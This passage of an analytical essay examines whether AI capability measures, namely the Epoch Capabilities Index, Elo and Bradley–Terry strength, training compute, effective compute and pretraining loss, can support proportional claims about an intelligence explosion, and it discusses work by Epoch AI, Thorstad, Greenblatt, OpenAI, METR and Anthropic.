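The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so GPT-5 looks 66% better. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That puts GPT-4 at about 126, so GPT-5 looks only 19% better. Neither percentage is meaningful,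 so the ECI, like IQ, cannot support the ratio version of the thesis.

Epoch AI makes the scores easier to interpret by converting them into expected results on particular benchmarks. In the underlying data, the original GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, but only 1% of the problems in a mock version of a hard American mathematics competition. GPT-5, on a medium setting, solved 87% of the mock competition and 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of much harder problems.

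The additive version needs meaningful gaps, and the ECI's gaps depend on the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above one that scores 50%, and a model that scores 98% is two units higher again. If the curve were instead a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, the step from 88% to 98% would be only about a quarter as large as the step from 50% to 88%. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, with each explaining about 87% of the variation in scores.

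This matters less for the index than for a single benchmark, because a model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of a harder one. Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects the gaps between neighbouring models more than the long-run trend. To show this, he replaces every ECI score with the model's rank and gets a very similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97.

Lewis explains that this similarity is not very reassuring, because ranks make a poor scale. Suppose a company has built a model far ahead of all others. If it releases the model at once, the top rank rises by one. If it instead releases a hundred versions, each slightly better than the last and ending with that same model, the top rank rises by a hundred.

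### Whether ten points always mean the same

Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch does not claim that other things people care about rise linearly with the index. The length of task a model can complete, for example, may rise much faster. Epoch also warns that the slope of a trend has no meaning by itself, although a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

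The claim starts from Ho and colleagues' assumption that a model's score rises in proportion to its capability on benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Overlapping benchmarks extend this relationship over a much wider range of capability.

Some of the results support the assumption. The scores of the best models rise roughly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, and Ho and colleagues also find that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Because the method uses no information about release dates or computing power, a badly distorted scale would be unlikely to produce such simple patterns.

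But the patterns are just as simple on the exponential of the ECI. On that scale, the same models would improve by a constant percentage each year, and capability would grow as a power of computation. So the straight lines don't show whether the machines' capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

People's impressions do not always match the index either. Ho and colleagues report that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although their method suggests that the later step may have been twice as large. They suggest this may be because more notable models appeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people saw the improvement in smaller pieces. If so, impressions cannot easily confirm that equal steps on the index are equally impressive.

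Lewis's main worry is that researchers design benchmarks to separate the current best models and those expected soon, so the measuring instrument changes along with the models it measures. If progress slows while each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability, scores could change as much as before. Lewis argues that the statistical method can distinguish slower progress from narrower benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

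Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by randomly removing some of them in each of 100 trials. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, so no single benchmark determines the result. But random removal cannot reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. The blog post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that such biases are likely. It argues that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

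### The acceleration of 2024

The dispute matters most for a change that appeared in 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of growth curve on four measures of progress. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates on the ECI at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

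Lewis suggests that part of this could come from the scale. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. He calculates that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. If the new benchmarks shifted what the index measures as general capability towards the skills of reasoning models, those models would seem to improve faster than they did.

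Epoch AI's fourth measure does little to decide between these explanations. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. This is what we would expect if Lewis is right, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and did not change in 2024. But Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. It adds that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

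If progress suddenly doubles in speed when models reach a certain level, every smooth rescaling still shows it doubling there, because the rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same factor. Only a rescaling with a sharp bend at exactly that level could remove the change. Lewis in effect proposes that the ECI has something like this bend where the newer benchmarks take over from the older ones.

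The two rates on the ECI are hard to compare because they come from different parts of the scale. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models ends at 135.6, in February 2025, and its line for reasoning models starts at 137.3, in September 2024. If both lines passed through the same level, the ratio of their speeds there would be the same on every smooth scale. Because they don't, a scale that compressed the levels above 137 would bring the two rates closer together without changing the order of any models. The claim that progress became more than twice as fast therefore depends on how the scale spaces its levels, whereas the finding that new models outranked all earlier ones depends only on their order.

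### Elo points and winning odds

This problem does not arise in the same form for Elo ratings, because a given lead means the same odds anywhere on the scale. A lead of 400 points, for example, means odds of 10 to 1.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A model named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry makes the same predictions as Elo. It gives each player a strength s, and player A beats player B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). If A has three times B's strength, A wins at odds of 3 to 1. An Elo rating R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400), so 400 more points means ten times the strength.

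Lewis explains that Bradley–Terry strength is a true ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. The scale also passes Stevens's squaring check, because squaring the strengths would turn a threefold ratio between two players into a ninefold one, which would no longer give the odds.

The model can be wrong about a particular game. It implies that if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A beats C at 9 to 1, which can be checked against actual results. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, no set of strengths would predict the results correctly.

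Where the model holds, both versions of the proportionality thesis have a clear meaning. Suppose each machine designs a successor rated 100 Elo points above itself. The additive version is then true of Elo ratings, and the ratio version is true of strength, which rises by a factor of 1.78 each generation. Both versions describe the same progress, in which every new machine has the same odds of beating its designer.

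The two scales can nevertheless give very different impressions of the returns to computing power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every doubling of computation adds 100 Elo points. If C is computation relative to some starting point, Elo rises by 100·log₂C, while strength is multiplied by 10^(0.25·log₂C), or about C^0.83.

| Computation | Gain in Elo | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 332 | 6.8 times |
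| 100 times | 664 | 46 times |
| 1,000 times | 997 | 310 times |

If each doubling of computation adds 100 Elo points, the rating grows logarithmically, and each further 332 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. Strength grows only slightly less than in proportion to computation. It would grow exactly in proportion if each doubling added just over 120 points, and faster if each added more.

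### Winning odds outside contests

Strength measures something real on a ratio scale, but that something may not be ability. Lewis notes that the best chess engines would not lose to a human even over millions of games, yet few people would call them millions of times better at chess. They win partly by finding better moves, but mainly by avoiding the clear mistakes that humans make. Strong engines also draw with each other so often that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions, and the choice of positions affects how large the difference between two engines appears.

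The rules of the contest also affect the odds. If one player beats another at odds of 2 to 1 in single games, the same player wins a best-of-three match at about 2.9 to 1. Odds of 10 to 1 become about 42 to 1. The measured differences in strength grow unevenly, even though no player has improved. More luck in a game brings the odds closer to even.

The method can be applied to ordinary tests by treating each question as an opponent and each right answer as a win, but this brings back the original problem. In Lewis's example, one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4. The first has 50% more marks. The first person's odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and the second's are 2 to 3, so by this method the first has 2.25 times the strength of the second. Neither figure measures how much better the first person is at mathematics. Similarly, a model that beats another in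 99.9% of programming contests has about a thousand times its strength in those contests, but may not be close to a thousand times better at programming.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* treats Elo as a precise measurement of something narrow, useful mainly in combination with other information. If two systems compete for a market or a military advantage, a small difference in skill may decide who wins almost every time, and the winning odds that Elo measures would capture this better than a test score. But designing a better machine usually means solving a technical problem, which does not get easier because the designer would beat its rivals at 100 to 1. If no rival can solve the problem, a designer could have very high odds of beating them all and still be unable to build anything better than itself.

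## Compute and its logarithm

Engineers measure computing power, or compute, by counting the elementary arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. This requires neither test questions nor opponents. The count has a true zero, and twice as many operations is twice as much compute in any unit. Compute also passes Stevens's squaring check, because squaring the counts would change these multiples. Both versions of the proportionality thesis therefore have a definite meaning on this scale.

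But compute measures what goes into a machine, and it is an unreliable guide even to which of two machines is better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the 1990s, IBM used a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

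### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for improvements in training methods. A model's effective compute is the number of operations a fixed reference method would need to match its performance. Suppose the reference is an old method that needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only 10²⁴. A model trained with the new method using 10²⁴ operations then has an effective compute of 10²⁵.

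The definition of effective compute uses performance scores only to decide when two models match, so rescaling the scores makes no difference. This avoids the dispute over how far apart benchmark scores should be. Instead, two levels of performance are far apart if the reference method needs far more computation to reach one than the other.

Ho and colleagues estimate efficiency gains with the formula

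C = k log F + b.

Here C is a model's capability on their benchmark scale, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its training method. They estimate the slope k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models give an average k of 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the most capable models, b rises by about 0.30 units a year, equivalent to using about six times as much compute.

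The result depends heavily on the reference family. The slope is 0.20 for LLaMA 2 but only 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year overall, so by this formula their effective compute grows about 16-fold a year with LLaMA 2 as the reference and almost 100-fold with LLaMA 3.1.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case. It compares Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called LSTMs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The paper then considers a series of Transformers with a further improvement that halves the compute they need. If each model uses more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year,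 while efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The 63% is an extrapolation from experiments on very small networks, but the comparison shows how completely a growth rate can depend on the network chosen as the reference.

This dependence is only a limited problem for the proportionality thesis. Under both Ho and colleagues' formula and the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, changing the reference family raises effective compute to a power and multiplies it by a constant. Rescalings of this kind, such as squaring, do not affect whether the ratio version of the thesis is true. But if the reference method stops improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute would let it match the best new models, and their effective compute would be undefined.

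Effective compute also depends on the task. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates for images and language. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. A model that is good at several tasks may therefore have a different effective compute for each.

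Epoch AI collected estimates of annual efficiency gains for language models that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Much of the difficulty is in choosing which models to compare. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain each month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

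The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold per year, based on models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them. A reader's comment on the paper attributes this high figure mainly to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another source of distortion. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

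### Thorstad's argument from hardware

Thorstad uses the growth of computing power to argue against an intelligence explosion. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, which has improved exponentially for decades, exponential growth in intelligence would require only that existing trends continue. But the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

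His other evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who studied how performance rises with compute in five fields.

| Field | Measure | Change with ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33 °F |
| Protein folding | Similarity of predicted and real structures, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points |
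| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points |

In each field, multiplying compute by ten adds roughly the same amount to performance, so exponential growth in compute brings only linear gains. Thorstad infers that intelligence grows less than proportionally with compute. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially.

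He anticipates the objection that these measures are only imperfectly related to intelligence. He replies that defenders of the intelligence explosion are welcome to supply other measures that show consistent exponential growth, but that so far they have supplied no plausible ones.

### Whether the gains are linear

The chess and Go results already contain a measure that can grow exponentially, Bradley–Terry strength. A tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a player's odds of winning, and therefore its Bradley–Terry strength, by about four. If compute doubles every year, a program's Elo rating grows linearly, by about 73 points a year, while its strength grows exponentially, by about 52% a year.

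Strength is still sublinear in compute, but Thorstad's conclusion does not follow. His last step holds if intelligence is the logarithm of compute, because exponential growth in compute then produces only linear growth in intelligence. It fails if intelligence is a fixed power of compute, such as the square root, which is also sublinear. If compute quadrupled every year, intelligence would then double every year, so both would grow exponentially.

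Thompson and colleagues' data do not clearly favour a logarithm over a power law. They also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these often did about as well. In chess, the logarithmic curve explains 88% of the variation in ratings, and the power law explains 80% of the variation in the logarithm of ratings. In Go, the figures are 49% and 63%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because they describe variation in different quantities. A power law for Elo ratings also means little, since Elo has no true zero.

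The protein score and the drilling success rate cannot exceed 100, so neither could show sustained exponential growth however good the machines became. BP increased its compute about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that would add 228 points to its success rate. This figure is possible only because the analysis first removes the downward trend that occurs as companies use up the easiest places to find oil. The protein result is also weak because it rests on only five systems.

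Even within a single field, such as weather forecasting, much can depend on the measure. Besides the size of errors, one could measure how many days ahead a forecast stays accurate. On Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, making a five-day forecast as accurate as a three-day one takes about 700 times more compute, or about 27 times more for each extra day. The number of accurate days therefore also rises linearly while compute rises exponentially, so this measure does not help Thorstad's opponents. Measuring resolution would help them. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells, and halving the cells' size in all three dimensions takes eight times more compute, so exponential growth in compute allows exponentially finer cells. But resolution is a feature of the forecasting method, and people who rely on forecasts care more about the errors.

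Thorstad's argument remains strong against anyone who simply equates intelligence with hardware. He asks them for a notion of intelligence on which a 33-million-fold increase makes sense and which supports the explosion argument. They would have to explain why more intelligence of this kind brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design machines, and why a machine a few orders of magnitude above humans would have godlike powers. A measure that grows exponentially is not enough, since chess programs have grown exponentially in Bradley–Terry strength and cannot design anything.

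### The case for the logarithm

Measuring intelligence by the logarithm of compute avoids the claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in transistors is about 7.5 steps, each a tenfold increase. The logarithm is also well defined as an interval scale, because changing the unit of compute only adds a constant to it.

The way models improve on benchmarks is one reason to think that the logarithm of compute is a naturally spaced scale. Ho and colleagues note that scores generally follow a rough S-curve as compute increases. Suppose that raising a score from 10% to 50% takes ten times more compute, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes another tenfold increase. These two steps have the same length on a logarithmic axis, and the curve is symmetrical, whereas on an axis of raw compute the second step is ten times as long as the first. Psychologists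 use the same symmetrical curve to score human test-takers, with ability in place of log-compute. Multiplying compute by a given factor would then be like adding a fixed amount of human ability. If so, exponential growth in compute would bring steady growth in intelligence, and an explosion would require compute to grow much faster than exponentially.

Some problems also have their own logarithmic structure. If a game offers ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means considering a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten, so search depth rises with the logarithm of compute. But depth is not the same as skill, and searching deeper may help more in some positions than in others.

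A more serious weakness of the argument from S-curves is that a well-fitting curve cannot show that equal steps of log-compute are equal steps of intelligence. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds of success rises in proportion to log-compute, which is the same as saying that the odds themselves rise as a power of compute. Either log-compute or a power of compute could therefore serve as the measure of ability, and both fit the benchmark results equally well. Lewis raises the same problem for the ECI.

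Equal steps on the logarithmic scale can also differ greatly in usefulness. In the benchmark example, the tenfold increase in compute before the two already mentioned would have raised the score from about 1.2% to 10%. Suppose a research problem has to be solved only once, and a model can make 20 independent attempts at it. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, the model has a 22% chance of solving the problem. At 10% per attempt its chance is 88%, and at 50% it is almost certain to succeed. The first tenfold increase therefore helps far more with this problem than the next one.

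### Tenfold compute in human terms

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to express effective compute in terms of human ability. For systems that have already matched top human researchers, Greenblatt guesses that each further tenfold increase in effective compute would allow three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast. Each copy would be about 1.2 standard deviations better, measured by the spread of ability among people in a given profession.

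The figure of 1.2 comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on a set of American exams, and Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one standard deviation over the previous model in programming contests and competition mathematics. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar.

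Other evidence suggests larger gains. Extrapolating from the relationship between human brain size and IQ gives 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The training record of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt gives more weight to the language models, partly because brain size may be correlated with other causes of high IQ.

The conversion also requires a choice of scale. Greenblatt offers a second version in which each tenfold increase improves a system's rank within a profession 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. Beyond the best human, rank refers to imaginary populations, so a further tenfold improvement in rank means being the best on ten Earths. The two versions agree over only part of the range. On a bell curve, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves an average professional's rank about 4-fold, but improves the rank of someone already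 four standard deviations above average more than 300-fold.

Greenblatt thinks rank may work better near the top of the human range, but he prefers standard deviations overall. One reason is that he thinks the best Go program developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, so rank seems to understate progress beyond humans. But using standard deviations beyond the human range means extending a bell curve to levels where there are no people to measure.

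The post's median forecast is that fully automating AI research would bring six tenfold increases in the first year. At 1.2 standard deviations each, these would add 7.2 and take systems from just below the best humans to about six standard deviations above them. There would also be several hundred times as many copies, each running almost four times as fast. Greenblatt warns that returns could diminish soon after systems pass the human range. The best researchers at AI companies seem to achieve much more than typical ones, which is evidence against diminishing returns, but this comparison covers only humans.

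### One history on five scales

Greenblatt estimates that effective compute from all sources has recently grown about 15-fold a year. The table uses a round figure of tenfold. Its task lengths come from a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to convert a model's capability into the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take.

| Year | Effective compute | Increase in log₁₀ of compute | Gain in Ho and colleagues' capability | Task length | Greenblatt's standard deviations gained |
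|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 0.77 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.16 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 1.55 | 302 | 4.8 |

Effective compute and task length grow explosively, while the other three measures rise by the same amount every year. All five describe the same models, so someone who finds the compute column alarming but the column for its logarithm reassuring is reacting to the scale.

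"A hundred times the human level" has no meaning as a definition of superintelligence on the logarithmic scale, because the target depends on the unit of compute. Suppose a machine at the human level has an effective compute of 10²⁵ operations, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. On the scale of effective compute, the target is 10²⁷, which machines reach in two years. On the logarithmic scale, the human level is 25 and the target is 2,500, which stands for 10²⁵⁰⁰ operations and is 2,475 years away. Counting in trillions of operations would put the human level at 13 and the target at 1,300, only 1,287 years away. A change of unit cannot change when superintelligence arrives, so anyone who measures intelligence by log-compute has to define superintelligence as a distance above the human level, or by what such a machine could do.

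## Prediction loss as a measure of intelligence

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They measure the result by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text it has never seen. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed log-perplexity as a measure that rival developers could share. Log-perplexity requires no exam questions and no assumption about S-shaped curves, so it might suit the proportionality thesis better than a benchmark index.

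### Prediction and compression

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, and the prediction loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

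Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text better can also compress it better. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that storing a token to which the model gave probability p takes at least −log₂p bits, if the decoder has the same model. The three tokens above take 1, 2 and 0.32 bits. For long texts, arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. Dividing log-perplexity by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it into bits per token.

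Log-perplexity measures file length on a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. Doubling the loss doubles the length of the compressed text in any unit, and a loss of zero means that the model was certain of every token. The link between shorter files and greater intelligence is less obvious. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness it. In a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI staff member made a looser version of the claim, saying that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

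### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The losses below come from Pachocki's post, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. The other two columns follow from the losses.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
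| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Models from which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they met a concrete standard for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

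If the tokens are the same throughout, lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the compressed code only 23% shorter, yet that drop took OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to new results in mathematics. Equal savings in bits can differ greatly in importance. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, ten of which express its central idea. Raising the model's probability for each of those ten from 10% to 90% lowers the average loss by 0.022, and so does raising it for each of the other 990 from 90% to 92%. The first change might make a failing program work, while a user might never notice the second.

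### The bend in 2026

Two days after OpenAI released its figures, the evaluation organisation METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper describes the losses of 13 models and fits a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. On this line, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

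This acceleration depends less on the choice of scale than the one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models cover different levels. Here the two parts of the line meet at the bend, so any smooth rescaling preserves the 7.1-fold change in speed at that point.

The data are a bigger source of doubt. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the early trend of 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it. The slow early trend therefore averages one large step and a long flat stretch, and the size of the acceleration depends on which of them one compares with 2026.

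Part of the flat stretch could come from how OpenAI splits text into tokens. It changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a model's loss rises from 0.90 to 1.00 even if it compresses the code as well as before. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits having only a small amount of held-out text.

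### The unknown floor

Researchers summarise the relationship between loss and training compute in a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because some of the text is unpredictable. For example, even a perfect model could not always predict whether a programmer will name a variable "count" or "total". The rest, L − E, is the removable loss. Multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the removable loss by the same percentage.

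If compute grows at a steady exponential rate and the training method stays the same, the loss should fall more and more slowly. OpenAI's loss fell faster and faster in 2026, which suggests better methods or data, or much faster growth in compute. Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish these explanations.

The meaning of "proportionate" also depends on the floor. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 is 5% of the total loss. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall is 20% of the removable loss, which goes from 0.20 to 0.16. Perplexity falls by about 4%, from 2.23 to 2.14. Loss has two reasonable zeros, certainty about every token and the best possible prediction, whereas only one of the Celsius and kelvin zeros has a physical meaning.

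The choice can decide whether returns are diminishing. Imagine a third model with a loss of 0.728.

| Assumed floor | Reduction in removable loss, 0.80 to 0.76 | Reduction in removable loss, 0.76 to 0.728 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.50 | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 53% |

The three models and their losses are the same in every row. The second gain is smaller than the first with a floor of 0.50, equal to it with a floor of 0.60, and larger with a floor of 0.70. If intelligence is the reciprocal of removable loss, so that halving removable loss doubles intelligence, the models satisfy the ratio version of the proportionality thesis when the floor is 0.60 or 0.70 and violate it when the floor is 0.50.

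The additive version does worse on this scale. If each generation had to lower the loss by at least 0.04, machines starting at 0.76 would reach a floor of 0.60 in four generations and could not lower it any more. The 2026 trend cannot last either. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to a floor of 0.60 in about a year, and to zero in just under five. No possible model can predict OpenAI's code better than the floor on average, but two models that are both close to it could still differ in how well they design machines.

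Nobody knows where the floor is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this uncertainty among four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Pachocki presumably thinks the floor is below 0.68, given what he expects of models at that loss. In principle, researchers could estimate it by training models with the same method and increasing amounts of compute, but the early part of such a curve looks similar for very different floors. Suppose the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76 when compute rises by some factor. After another such increase, the scaling law predicts 0.728 if the floor is 0.60 and 0.722 if it is zero. After ten such increases from the start, the predictions are 0.62 and 0.48 respectively.

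If the floor were known to be 0.60, cutting the removable loss of a model at 0.76 to a hundredth would lower its loss to 0.6016, and cutting it to a fiftieth would lower it to 0.6032. A small sample of held-out code still might not distinguish the two resulting models, although the first would be twice as intelligent as the second on the reciprocal scale. So loss cannot yet support a claim that one model is a particular number of times as intelligent as another, including Chalmers's example of a hundred times the human level.

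### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's measure of overall capability. The same article quotes another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, often far less. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain their progress.

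Loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers and actions. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But each company measures loss on its own code. According to the Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan holds that only the slopes of the loss curves, not the losses, can be compared between companies.

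Even the slopes may not be comparable between companies' datasets. If half the tokens in one company's code were standard phrases that every model already predicts almost perfectly, the same models' loss would fall only half as fast on all the code as on the remaining tokens alone. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies. Until one exists, comparisons are sound only between models tested on the same dataset.

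One of three drawbacks Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage reproduces his comparison of OpenAI's prediction losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both that index and the public ECI.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
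| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. The last two rows of the table are a worse problem for loss as a measure of intelligence, because GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. No rescaling of loss could make that order agree with the index.

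These pairs are also a problem for the design function, which requires any two designers at the same level to have the same design ability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much better at programming and mathematics, so it would be surprising if it were no better at designing machines. An AI designs its successor after its own reinforcement learning, but loss measures the AI before that stage.

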